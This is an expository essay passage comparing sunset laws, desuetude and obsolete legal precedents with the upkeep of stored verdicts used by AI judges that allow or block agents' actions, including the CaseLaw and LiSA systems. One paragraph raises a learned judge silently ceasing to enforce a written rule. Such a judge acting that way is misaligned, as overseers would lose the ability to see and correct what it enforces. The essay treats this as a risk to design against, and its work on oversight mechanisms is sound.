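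An agency can lapse while its work continues. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued the Texas Lottery Commission, which ceased to exist on 1 September. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave the lottery a new expiry date in 2029. In 2009 the bill to continue the transport department failed, and the Legislature needed a special session to keep it open.

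### How often a review ends anything

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews in Texas since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes (7%) and consolidate another 54 (9%), so about five reviews in six did neither. These percentages are shares of reviews. Some agencies have had several reviews, so the share of agencies that Texas eventually abolished is higher than 7%.

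Many of the agencies that survived had to change. Since 2001 the Legislature has passed 80% of the legal changes the commission recommended. One review found that the state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, and led the state to cut its licence and permit types from 75 to 36. But that review came in 2018–19, more than 40 years after Texas introduced the system, so a state with sunset reviews can still keep very old rules.

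The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, objects that special interests have come to use sunset bills to enlarge government. Legislators have to pass a bill to keep an agency from expiring, which makes that bill a good place to attach other proposals.

The commission says it has saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its funding. At that ratio, it has cost about $65 million, or at least $107,000 per review, not counting agencies' and legislators' time. The savings are much less certain than the cost because they include forecasts. The commission expects its 2025 reviews to save $135 million over five years, but its staff attribute $147 million in savings to a single change in how prisons place people in rehabilitation programmes, so without that change the reviews would have a net cost.

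Australia sets expiry dates for legislative instruments, the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under an Act. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) explains that an instrument normally expires on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after its tenth anniversary. Parliament receives a list of expiring instruments 18 months ahead, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Repeal, Disallowance and Sunsetting*. The responsible agency pays for the review and can let the instrument lapse or remake it, with or without changes. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 11* adds that either house can also vote to keep it in force.

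According to Penny Wong's ministerial announcement *Gillard Government Cuts Red Tape*, reviewing one instrument at a time was sometimes cumbersome and confusing for businesses. The Australian government can now adjust expiry dates to review related instruments together.

### Desuetude and the test in West Virginia

Desuetude is much older than sunset laws. Writing for West Virginia's highest court in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, Neely (1992) traces it to Roman law, in which a people could repeal a statute by silently abandoning it as well as by voting. The opinion also sets out the best-known modern American test for desuetude.

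The manager of an oil company had embezzled almost $400,000. Charles Printz, a lawyer and the owner's son, wrote to offer the manager a choice between repaying the money on strict terms and facing prosecution. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting someone, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted the court to reprimand Printz publicly. The court dismissed the charges and held that disuse had made this part of the statute void.

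The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals applied this three-element test again in *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), which concerned a pawnbroker and a 1981 statute requiring dealers to record and report purchases of precious metals.

| Element | Evidence in the 1992 case | Evidence in the 2003 case |
|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong only because a statute forbids it | A ban on seeking repayment this way "defies both human nature and good sense" | The statute only regulates a trade |
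| People have violated the statute openly and widely for a long time | A legal handbook treats such negotiations as legitimate | No business in the county was filing the reports |
| The authorities have a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it | The last reported prosecution under the statute was in 1938 | The sheriff found no record that anyone had ever enforced it in the county |

The first element protects laws against acts that are wrong in themselves. Neely's example is an obscure statute against axe murder, which a court should enforce even if nobody had used it since Lizzie Borden's trial in the 1890s. The second element matters because, without violations, a lack of prosecutions could mean that the law works.

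Neely rejects any rule that a statute lapses after a fixed number of years without use. A court has to ask whether the defendant had fair notice that prosecution was possible. It can strike out only the part of a statute that people have abandoned. For example, Printz could ask for the stolen money back, but demanding an extra $20,000 for silence would still have been extortion. The legislature can revive a lapsed statute by passing it again.

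The evidence on the third element was weak in both cases. Many prosecutions never produce a published opinion, so they don't appear in reported cases. The sheriff's empty records could mean that officials had decided not to enforce the law, but they would also be empty if nobody had ever checked the dealers' books.

### Scots law and the American objection

Scots law accepts desuetude for Acts of the old Scottish Parliament, which last sat in 1707, but requires more than age or disuse. According to a government answer in Hansard's *Acts of Parliaments of Scotland*, an unrepealed Act is presumed to be in force until someone proves in court that a contrary practice has replaced it. Stevenson (2018), in *APS and asps*, describes a case reported in 1992 in which a father sought legal authority over the affairs of his adult daughter, who had been badly injured in infancy. He relied on an Act of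 1585, and the judge rejected the argument that it was no longer in force. The new Scottish Parliament repealed the Act in 2000.

Members of the British Parliament debated the doctrine in 1819. As Hansard records, Sir John Newport objected that it let Scottish judges make law. Another member complained that nobody could tell which Acts were in force until a court had heard the arguments and the proof of custom. Scotland's Lord Advocate, its chief law officer, replied that a later custom could displace a statute just as a later statute could. He added that the Scottish Parliament had removed King James partly for prosecuting people under obsolete laws. The House voted 33 to 15 against an inquiry.

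Most American courts side with Newport. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court considered laws from 1872 and 1873 that forbade restaurants in Washington, D.C., to refuse service to Black customers. The authorities had ignored these laws for about 75 years. The Court held that failing to enforce a law doesn't repeal it, because repealing laws is as much the legislature's job as enacting them. It said long disuse could at most be a reason for leniency.

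That case is also a good practical argument against desuetude. People broke the law openly, the authorities let them, and the law's intended beneficiaries had little power to object. If disuse could repeal a law, officials who disliked this one could have abolished it by not enforcing it.

Guido Calabresi's *A Common Law in the Age of Statutes* (1982), which Neely cites, proposes a broader power for courts. They would be able to treat obsolete statutes much as they treat their own precedents, which they can revise when these no longer fit the rest of the law. The legislature would be free to respond. A busy legislature may leave a statute in place for decades after it has lost the support it would need to pass again.

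The objection to Calabresi's proposal is that it takes power from elected legislators and gives it to judges. It also changes who needs a legislative majority. Opponents of an old law now need one to repeal it, but if a court could set the law aside, its supporters would need one to restore it, and they might fail simply because the legislature was busy. The proposal is therefore most attractive when judges can reliably tell an obsolete law from one they merely dislike.

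### Expiry dates for stored judgments

A stored judgment is a ruling, such as "agents may restart the test server without asking", that a company keeps and applies to later cases of the same kind. If the company gives each ruling an expiry date, the question goes back to a person when the date passes. This works only if the learned judge looks up the ruling each time, since a fixed-rule judge trained on the ruling would need retraining once it expired.

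Suppose a company has 12,000 stored judgments that each expire after 12 months. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, 1,000 judgments come up for renewal every month. At three minutes each, renewing them takes 50 hours a month.

If all 12,000 expire together, reviewing them takes 600 hours. A team with 50 hours a month would need a year, and the average judgment would wait six months. To finish within the month, the team could spend only 15 seconds on each. This can easily happen by accident, because a company that labels most of its cases just before launching a judge gives them all the same expiry date. It can avoid the problem by giving the first set of judgments lives of one to 12 months, with the shortest for those that could do the most harm if wrong.

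Another solution, used in Australia, is to have instruments expire on two fixed dates a year and give agencies 18 months' notice. Agencies can then spread out the reviews even though many instruments expire on the same day.

Grouping judgments by subject, as Texas and Australia do with related bodies and rules, makes contradictions easier to see. The company could divide its 12,000 judgments into 12 subjects and review one subject a month. Each review would still take 50 hours. But if the overseers' view of a subject changed just after its review, the next renewals on that subject would be 11 months away. If each subject's dates were spread over the year instead, about 83 of its judgments would come up for renewal every month. If the new view changed a fifth of the subject's judgments, the next batch would contain about 17 reversals, enough to justify reviewing the whole subject early.

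Reviewing judgments only when a matching case arrives saves work, but someone has to wait for the answer. If 7,000 of the 12,000 judgments come up in a given year, the monthly review time falls from 50 hours to about 29.

### What happens after a judgment lapses

The comparison with law fails here. When a prohibition lapses, people may do what it prohibited without anyone making a further decision. But an agent may be waiting for a verdict when a stored judgment lapses, so the company needs a default.

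Allowing every action whose verdict has expired would turn lapsed prohibitions into permissions that no overseer had approved, while blocking them all would withdraw permissions that were still sound. Unless the action is irreversible, it is usually reasonable to keep the old verdict for a short, fixed period while a person checks it, much as a Texas agency has a year to wind down. The period needs a firm end, because otherwise a backlog of reviews would keep expired verdicts in force indefinitely.

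### How routine renewal defeats the purpose

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 judgments due this month are stale. A careful reviewer might catch 27 of them and renew the other 973. A reviewer who clicks "renew" every five seconds finishes in less than an hour and a half and catches none. All 30 then stay in force for another year, with a recent renewal date that makes them look more trustworthy.

The renewal rate barely distinguishes these reviewers, since it is 97.3% for one and 100% for the other. The high survival rate of Texas agencies therefore doesn't show that their reviews are a formality.

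Blind labelling prevents routine renewal because reviewers have to decide a representative case without seeing the old verdict. The three minutes in the example should allow for this. If reviewers have to see the old verdict, the company can mix in 20 judgments it already knows are stale, which adds an hour of review a month. A reviewer who renews most of these isn't reading them. The company must remove the stale judgments after the test so that none returns to use.

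### A disuse rule for stored judgments

An expiry date has no connection to whether a judgment is still right. A rule based on desuetude could act sooner, by withdrawing a judgment's force when overseers keep overriding it. West Virginia's three elements translate fairly well:

| Element in West Virginia | Equivalent for a stored judgment |
|---|---|
| The act is wrong only because a statute forbids it | Some judgments, such as a ban on copying customers' passwords, never lapse through disuse |
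| Open and widespread violation over a long time | Many cases in which the judgment came up, over several weeks |
| A conspicuous policy of not enforcing the law | Several overseers reviewed those cases and decided against the judgment |

Only decisions by overseers should count as evidence that a rule has lapsed. Users ignoring a rule doesn't show whether it is still valid, just as the behaviour of the restaurants in Washington didn't show whether the law was.

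The rule also has to use the share of reviews that end in an override, because a simple count would eventually remove sound judgments. Suppose reviewers mistakenly override a sound judgment 10% of the time, independently of one another. If a judgment lapses after five overrides, a sound one has about a 98% chance of lapsing within 100 reviews. If it lapses only when at least eight of the latest ten reviews end in an override, that chance is below one in 10,000. Under this second rule, a stale judgment that reviewers override 90% of the time would still have about a 93% chance of lapsing after its first ten reviews.

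This rule fails if reviewers defer to the verdict they are shown. The experiment with GPT-4's suggestions implied that they might override a stale judgment only 30% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least eight overrides in ten reviews is about 0.2%, so reviewers should not see the verdict in the reviews that count towards the rule.

A lack of overrides is harder to interpret. There may have been no matching cases, or nobody may have reviewed them, or overseers may have reviewed them and agreed with the judgment. Only the last supports keeping the judgment, so the company has to record reviews as well as overrides. A ban on deleting backups might also go unused for years because it has succeeded and agents have learned not to try.

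Desuetude raises a question of authority in a company, as in a state, because it lets the people who apply the rules undo the work of those who write them. The company can avoid most of this problem by suspending a judgment after repeated overrides and sending it to the rule's authors to repeal or reissue. It would be harder to justify giving a learned judge Calabresi's power to stop applying a written rule that newer rules seem to have overtaken. A court has to publish its reasons, and the legislature can answer them, but a learned judge that stopped enforcing a rule might go unnoticed until an audit. The learned judge should flag the conflict and keep applying the rule until the authors reply.

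## Obsolete precedents and libraries of past cases

Court decisions, like statutes, go out of date. A precedent is an earlier decision that gives a court a reason to decide a similar case the same way. Landes and Posner (1976) point out in *Legal Precedent* that a single decision usually creates only a narrow rule, and that a broad rule requires a string of decisions on slightly different facts. Some learned judges also work from a store of past decisions, so they, like courts, need to know which ones still apply.

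### How a precedent loses force

A court can overrule a precedent expressly, by declaring that it is no longer law, or by implication, by deciding later cases in a way that is incompatible with it. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court let investors sue their brokers over certain claims even if they had agreed to arbitrate. By the late 1980s the Court's other decisions favoured arbitration so strongly that a federal appeals court treated the 1953 ruling as obsolete. In 1989 the Supreme Court agreed and expressly overruled it, but told lower courts to follow any precedent that directly controls a case and leave overruling to the Supreme Court. A learned judge is in much the same position as the appeals court.

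Narrowing leaves a precedent in place but reduces what it covers. In 1966 the Court required police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. In 1984 it made an exception for urgent questions about public safety, in a case where officers had asked a suspect where his gun was before warning him.

A new statute can also make a precedent useless. Landes and Posner mention decisions that depended on the difference between two old forms of lawsuit, a difference that stopped mattering when statutes abolished both forms. Other precedents, such as a ruling on a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, fall out of use because their facts no longer occur. Lawyers stop citing them, so no court has to reject them.

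Later decisions don't change the text of an old opinion, so lawyers check a citator before relying on one. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and shows how each treated it, for example whether it followed the case, distinguished it (held that its facts were different), criticised it or overruled it. In KeyCite, a widely used American citator, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point. The lawyer still has to find out which point, since the rest of the case may still be good law.

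Implied overruling is harder to index because the later decision may never mention the earlier one. KeyCite therefore also warns about cases that rely on an overruled decision, even if no court has rejected them directly.

### Precedents as a capital stock

Landes and Posner treat precedents as a capital stock, like a firm's machines. The stock loses value as circumstances change, and new decisions replenish it:

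L_t = I_(t−1) + (1 − δ) · L_(t−1)

Here L_t is the stock of precedents in year t, I_(t−1) is the number added the year before, and δ is the share of the stock's value lost each year. If the stock is 10,000 and δ is 4%, courts must add 400 precedents a year to keep the stock constant.

In this model, the stock of precedents partly renews itself. When the precedents on a question are missing or outdated, the two sides of a dispute find it harder to predict who would win, so they are less likely to settle, and the resulting lawsuits produce new precedents. Across fields of law, a 10% higher depreciation rate was associated with about a 7% higher rate of new precedents relative to the stock.

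To estimate δ, Landes and Posner counted citations. Their main sample was 658 decisions by federal appeals courts in 1974 and 1975. For each age t, they divided C_t, the number of citations to decisions t years old, by I_t, the number of opinions that courts wrote in that year. Without this step, old decisions would look more obsolete than they are, because courts used to write fewer opinions. They then fitted the line

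ln(C_t / I_t) = α − δt

If judges chose citations without regard to a decision's value as precedent, δ, the yearly rate at which that value declines, would be about zero. Most estimates were between 2% and 7%. Across all fields, Supreme Court decisions lost 3.8% of their value a year and other courts' decisions lost 4.2%. Civil-rights law was changing quickly, and other courts' decisions in that field lost 33% a year.

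Landes and Posner also expected general precedents to last longer than specific ones. A broad principle of liability for accidents should outlast a ruling that railways must station flagmen at certain crossings. Supreme Court decisions, which they assumed were more general, did depreciate more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons.

### How quickly citations fall

In *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Black and Spriggs (2013) tracked how often courts cited each of the 6,299 decisions the Supreme Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms. Between a decision's first and twentieth years, the Supreme Court's citation rate fell by about 81% and the courts of appeals' by about 85%.

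If the Supreme Court figure came from a constant yearly loss over those 19 steps, the loss would be

1 − 0.19^(1/19) ≈ 8.4%

That rate is misleading because much of the fall comes early. According to Lee Epstein's review in Jotwell, the predicted chance of citation drops by 25% within five years of a decision, but by only 4% between years 15 and 20. If these are percentage points, as they presumably are, the early drop is about six times the later one, whereas a constant annual loss of 8.4% would make it less than four times as large. This may also help explain why Landes and Posner's rates are lower, since they fitted a single rate to about a century of decisions.

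An average rate of decline can also fail to match any actual decision. Suppose 80% of first-year citations go to decisions that lose a fifth of their citations every year, and the other 20% go to decisions that lose none. Total citations would fall by 79% over 19 years, close to the real figure, even though no decision loses 8% a year. Epstein notes that the Court still cites *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* but not *Cornelius v. Nutt*, although it decided both in 1985.

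It's also hard to predict which decisions will fade. Black and Spriggs tested ideology, features of the opinions and citation history, and few of these appreciably affected how quickly a decision faded. Citation history mattered most, but according to Epstein even its effect tended to disappear after about a decade.

Citations measure how much courts use a case, not whether it is valid. A sound precedent may get few citations because lawyers prefer a newer case that restates the same rule. Landes and Posner describe a "superprecedent", which is so clear that it prevents disputes and never comes up in court, though they think such cases are rare. Courts may also keep citing an overruled case to explain why it no longer applies. A company therefore shouldn't discard a stored ruling just because its learned judge seldom retrieves it.

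### Deciding posts by a vote of past cases

CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues developed at Xiaohongshu, keeps its standard in a library of labelled posts. Each stored case includes the original post, a structured summary, an embedding of its meaning, the label, the reason for the label and a similarity threshold. The system handles a new post as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap summarises the post, including any images or speech. It keeps suspicious passages word for word and adds the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
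2. A second model converts the summary into an embedding, and the system retrieves the 16 stored cases closest to it.
3. Each retrieved case casts one vote for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches its threshold. Cases whose risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches.
4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies to vote, a person decides.

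When a rule changes, moderators search for the affected cases and edit their labels and reasons, without changing the models or embeddings. The test with four new exemptions, which changed a fifth of all labels, measured average recall across the four risk levels.

| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with an edited library | 84% | 83% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also consults retrieved examples | 79% | 66% |
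| A language model given examples from a library that nobody edited | 65% | 54% |

Editing the library clearly works when the edits are right. But if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed new labels, so this approach still takes human work even though it avoids retraining. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they also edited Class-RAG's library, so the comparison with it is hard to interpret. All four exemptions loosened the policy, so the test provides no evidence about tightening. It also doesn't measure how many affected cases the moderators' search would miss.

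Voting gives some protection against missed cases. Suppose 11 stored cases vote on a post and all of them should have the new label. If the search had a 20% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the old label would win only about 1% of the time. But cases missed for the same reason often resemble one another, so the system would retrieve them together and they could outvote the corrected ones.

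Near-duplicate cases make the problem of obsolete precedents worse. When they made up three-quarters of a 40,000-case library, the average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5. Lu and colleagues warn that many almost identical cases can multiply a labelling error, and such cases would also multiply an outdated label.

CaseLaw also adds cases from its own moderation logs. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch becomes eligible to be added if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. If a rule change had made 3% of a batch's labels outdated and the rest were right, the batch would normally pass, and the library would again include cases labeled under the old rule, now with recent dates.

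### Learning rules from users' corrections

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses reports of mistakes to improve the decisions of a language model that allows or refuses AI agents' actions, without retraining it. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, such as one that lets people in confidential roles share public information. Software also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" verdicts, the software writes a local rule for each verdict, listing how the cases differ. In one example, it's acceptable to mention that someone attended a public lecture, but not that they attended an event held by a fringe group.

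When a new case arrives, the system retrieves similar cases and up to two rules of each kind. The model checks whether each one applies before it decides. If there is no usable rule, the model decides without any of the retrieved material.

A broad rule can't influence decisions until enough feedback supports it. If s pieces of feedback support a rule and c contradict it, the system calculates the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses the rule only if the result is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile is 0.05^(1/(s+1)), which is 0.549 for four supporting pieces of feedback and 0.607 for five, so a broad rule needs at least five. Local rules don't have to pass this test.

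| Version | F1, correct reports | F1, 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Model without stored rules | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| LiSA without the gate | 95.9 | 85.4 |
| LiSA without local rules | 93.1 | Not reported |

These are averages over three benchmarks, two on privacy and one on harmful actions by agents. Local rules contributed most of the gain over broad rules alone when reports were correct, and the gate mattered more when many reports were wrong. But each simulation lasted only five to ten days, and no rule changed during it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't fully capture live use, including evolving norms.

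The gate would probably slow the response to a real change. One of LiSA's broad rules had 170 pieces of supporting feedback and two contradictions. If overseers reversed the standard behind it, the rule would need about 110 more contradictions to fail the gate. A new rule with the opposite verdict could pass after five reports, but the model is instructed to prioritize rules with higher confidence.

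LiSA's local rules could also treat a change of standard as a difference between cases. If overseers used to refuse a kind of action and now allow it, similar cases will have opposite verdicts. The software would then look for differences in content, when the verdicts differ because of their dates. The company would also need to confirm that the overseers agree with what users report.

### When the closest case follows a repealed rule

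Retrieval by similarity finds the case that most resembles the new one, whether or not the rule applied in that case is still in force. After a repeal, the closest matches for newly permitted actions are likely to be old cases in which people blocked those actions. The old rule therefore has the most influence on the cases the repeal was meant to change.

CaseLaw can renew its library, much as the stock of precedents is renewed in Landes and Posner's model, because a post that matches no stored case goes to a person, whose verdict can be added. But if the post matches an obsolete case, the system applies that case and no person reviews the post. In court, the side hurt by an old precedent has a strong incentive to argue that it is out of date, but nobody makes that argument when a system retrieves an old case.

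The remedy is to give stored cases something like a citator, which lawyers use to check whether a precedent is still good law. Each case should record its date and the rules, rule versions, and earlier cases it relies on. CaseLaw stores a reason with each case and keeps versions of revised labels, but the reason doesn't affect the vote, and moderators still have to search for affected cases.

Suppose a company's rule 4 forbids agents from installing or updating software, except for security updates, and rule 9 forbids them from sending customer data outside the company. The overseers then repeal rule 4.

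| Case | Proposed action | Verdict | Relies on | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Install a spell checker | Block | Rule 4, version 1 | Suspended |
| B | Install a tool that uploads customer records | Block | Rule 4, version 1, and rule 9, version 2 | Flagged, but still votes because rule 9 supports the block |
| C | Update the spell checker | Block | Case A | Suspended, because it relies on case A |
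| D | Install a security update | Allow | The exception in rule 4, version 1 | Suspended |
| E | Email a customer list to a supplier | Block | Rule 9, version 2 | Unchanged |

Software can do most of this:

1. It flags every case that relies on the repealed rule.
2. It flags every case that relies on a flagged case, and repeats this step until it finds no more.
3. It suspends the flagged cases from voting, except those whose verdict another current rule fully supports.
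4. It sends the suspended cases to an overseer, who gives each one a verdict and a reason under the current rules.

Now an agent asks to install a grammar checker. The request's similarity is 0.94 to case A, 0.88 to C, 0.83 to D, 0.72 to B and 0.35 to E, and every case has a voting threshold of 0.80. Without the flags, A and C vote to block and D votes to allow, so the judge blocks the request. With the flags, no case qualifies to vote and the request goes to a person, who allows it. Once an overseer has reviewed A, C and D, all three will vote to allow similar requests.

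If a reviewer had recorded only rule 4 for case B, the software would have suspended the case, and an overseer in a hurry might have allowed the tool that uploads customer records. An amended rule needs the same procedure as a repealed one, although most of the flagged verdicts will probably still hold.

These links help less when overseers add a prohibition, because the company then has to search the stored approvals, as it would with old training labels.

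An unwritten change has no rule number to trace, but the system can detect when an overseer's verdict on a new case contradicts the stored cases that qualify to vote. It can then ask whether the old cases are now wrong, the new case differs from them, or the overseer made a mistake. If the old cases are wrong, the system suspends them and flags every case that relies on them. If the new case differs, the overseer records the difference.

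The dates of past cases can help show whether a standard has changed. If a group of similar cases has five blocks followed by five approvals, a change of standard is a likely explanation, since a random order would put all five blocks first only once in 252 times. An overseer should still check, because a new kind of request may have started to arrive at about the time the decisions changed.
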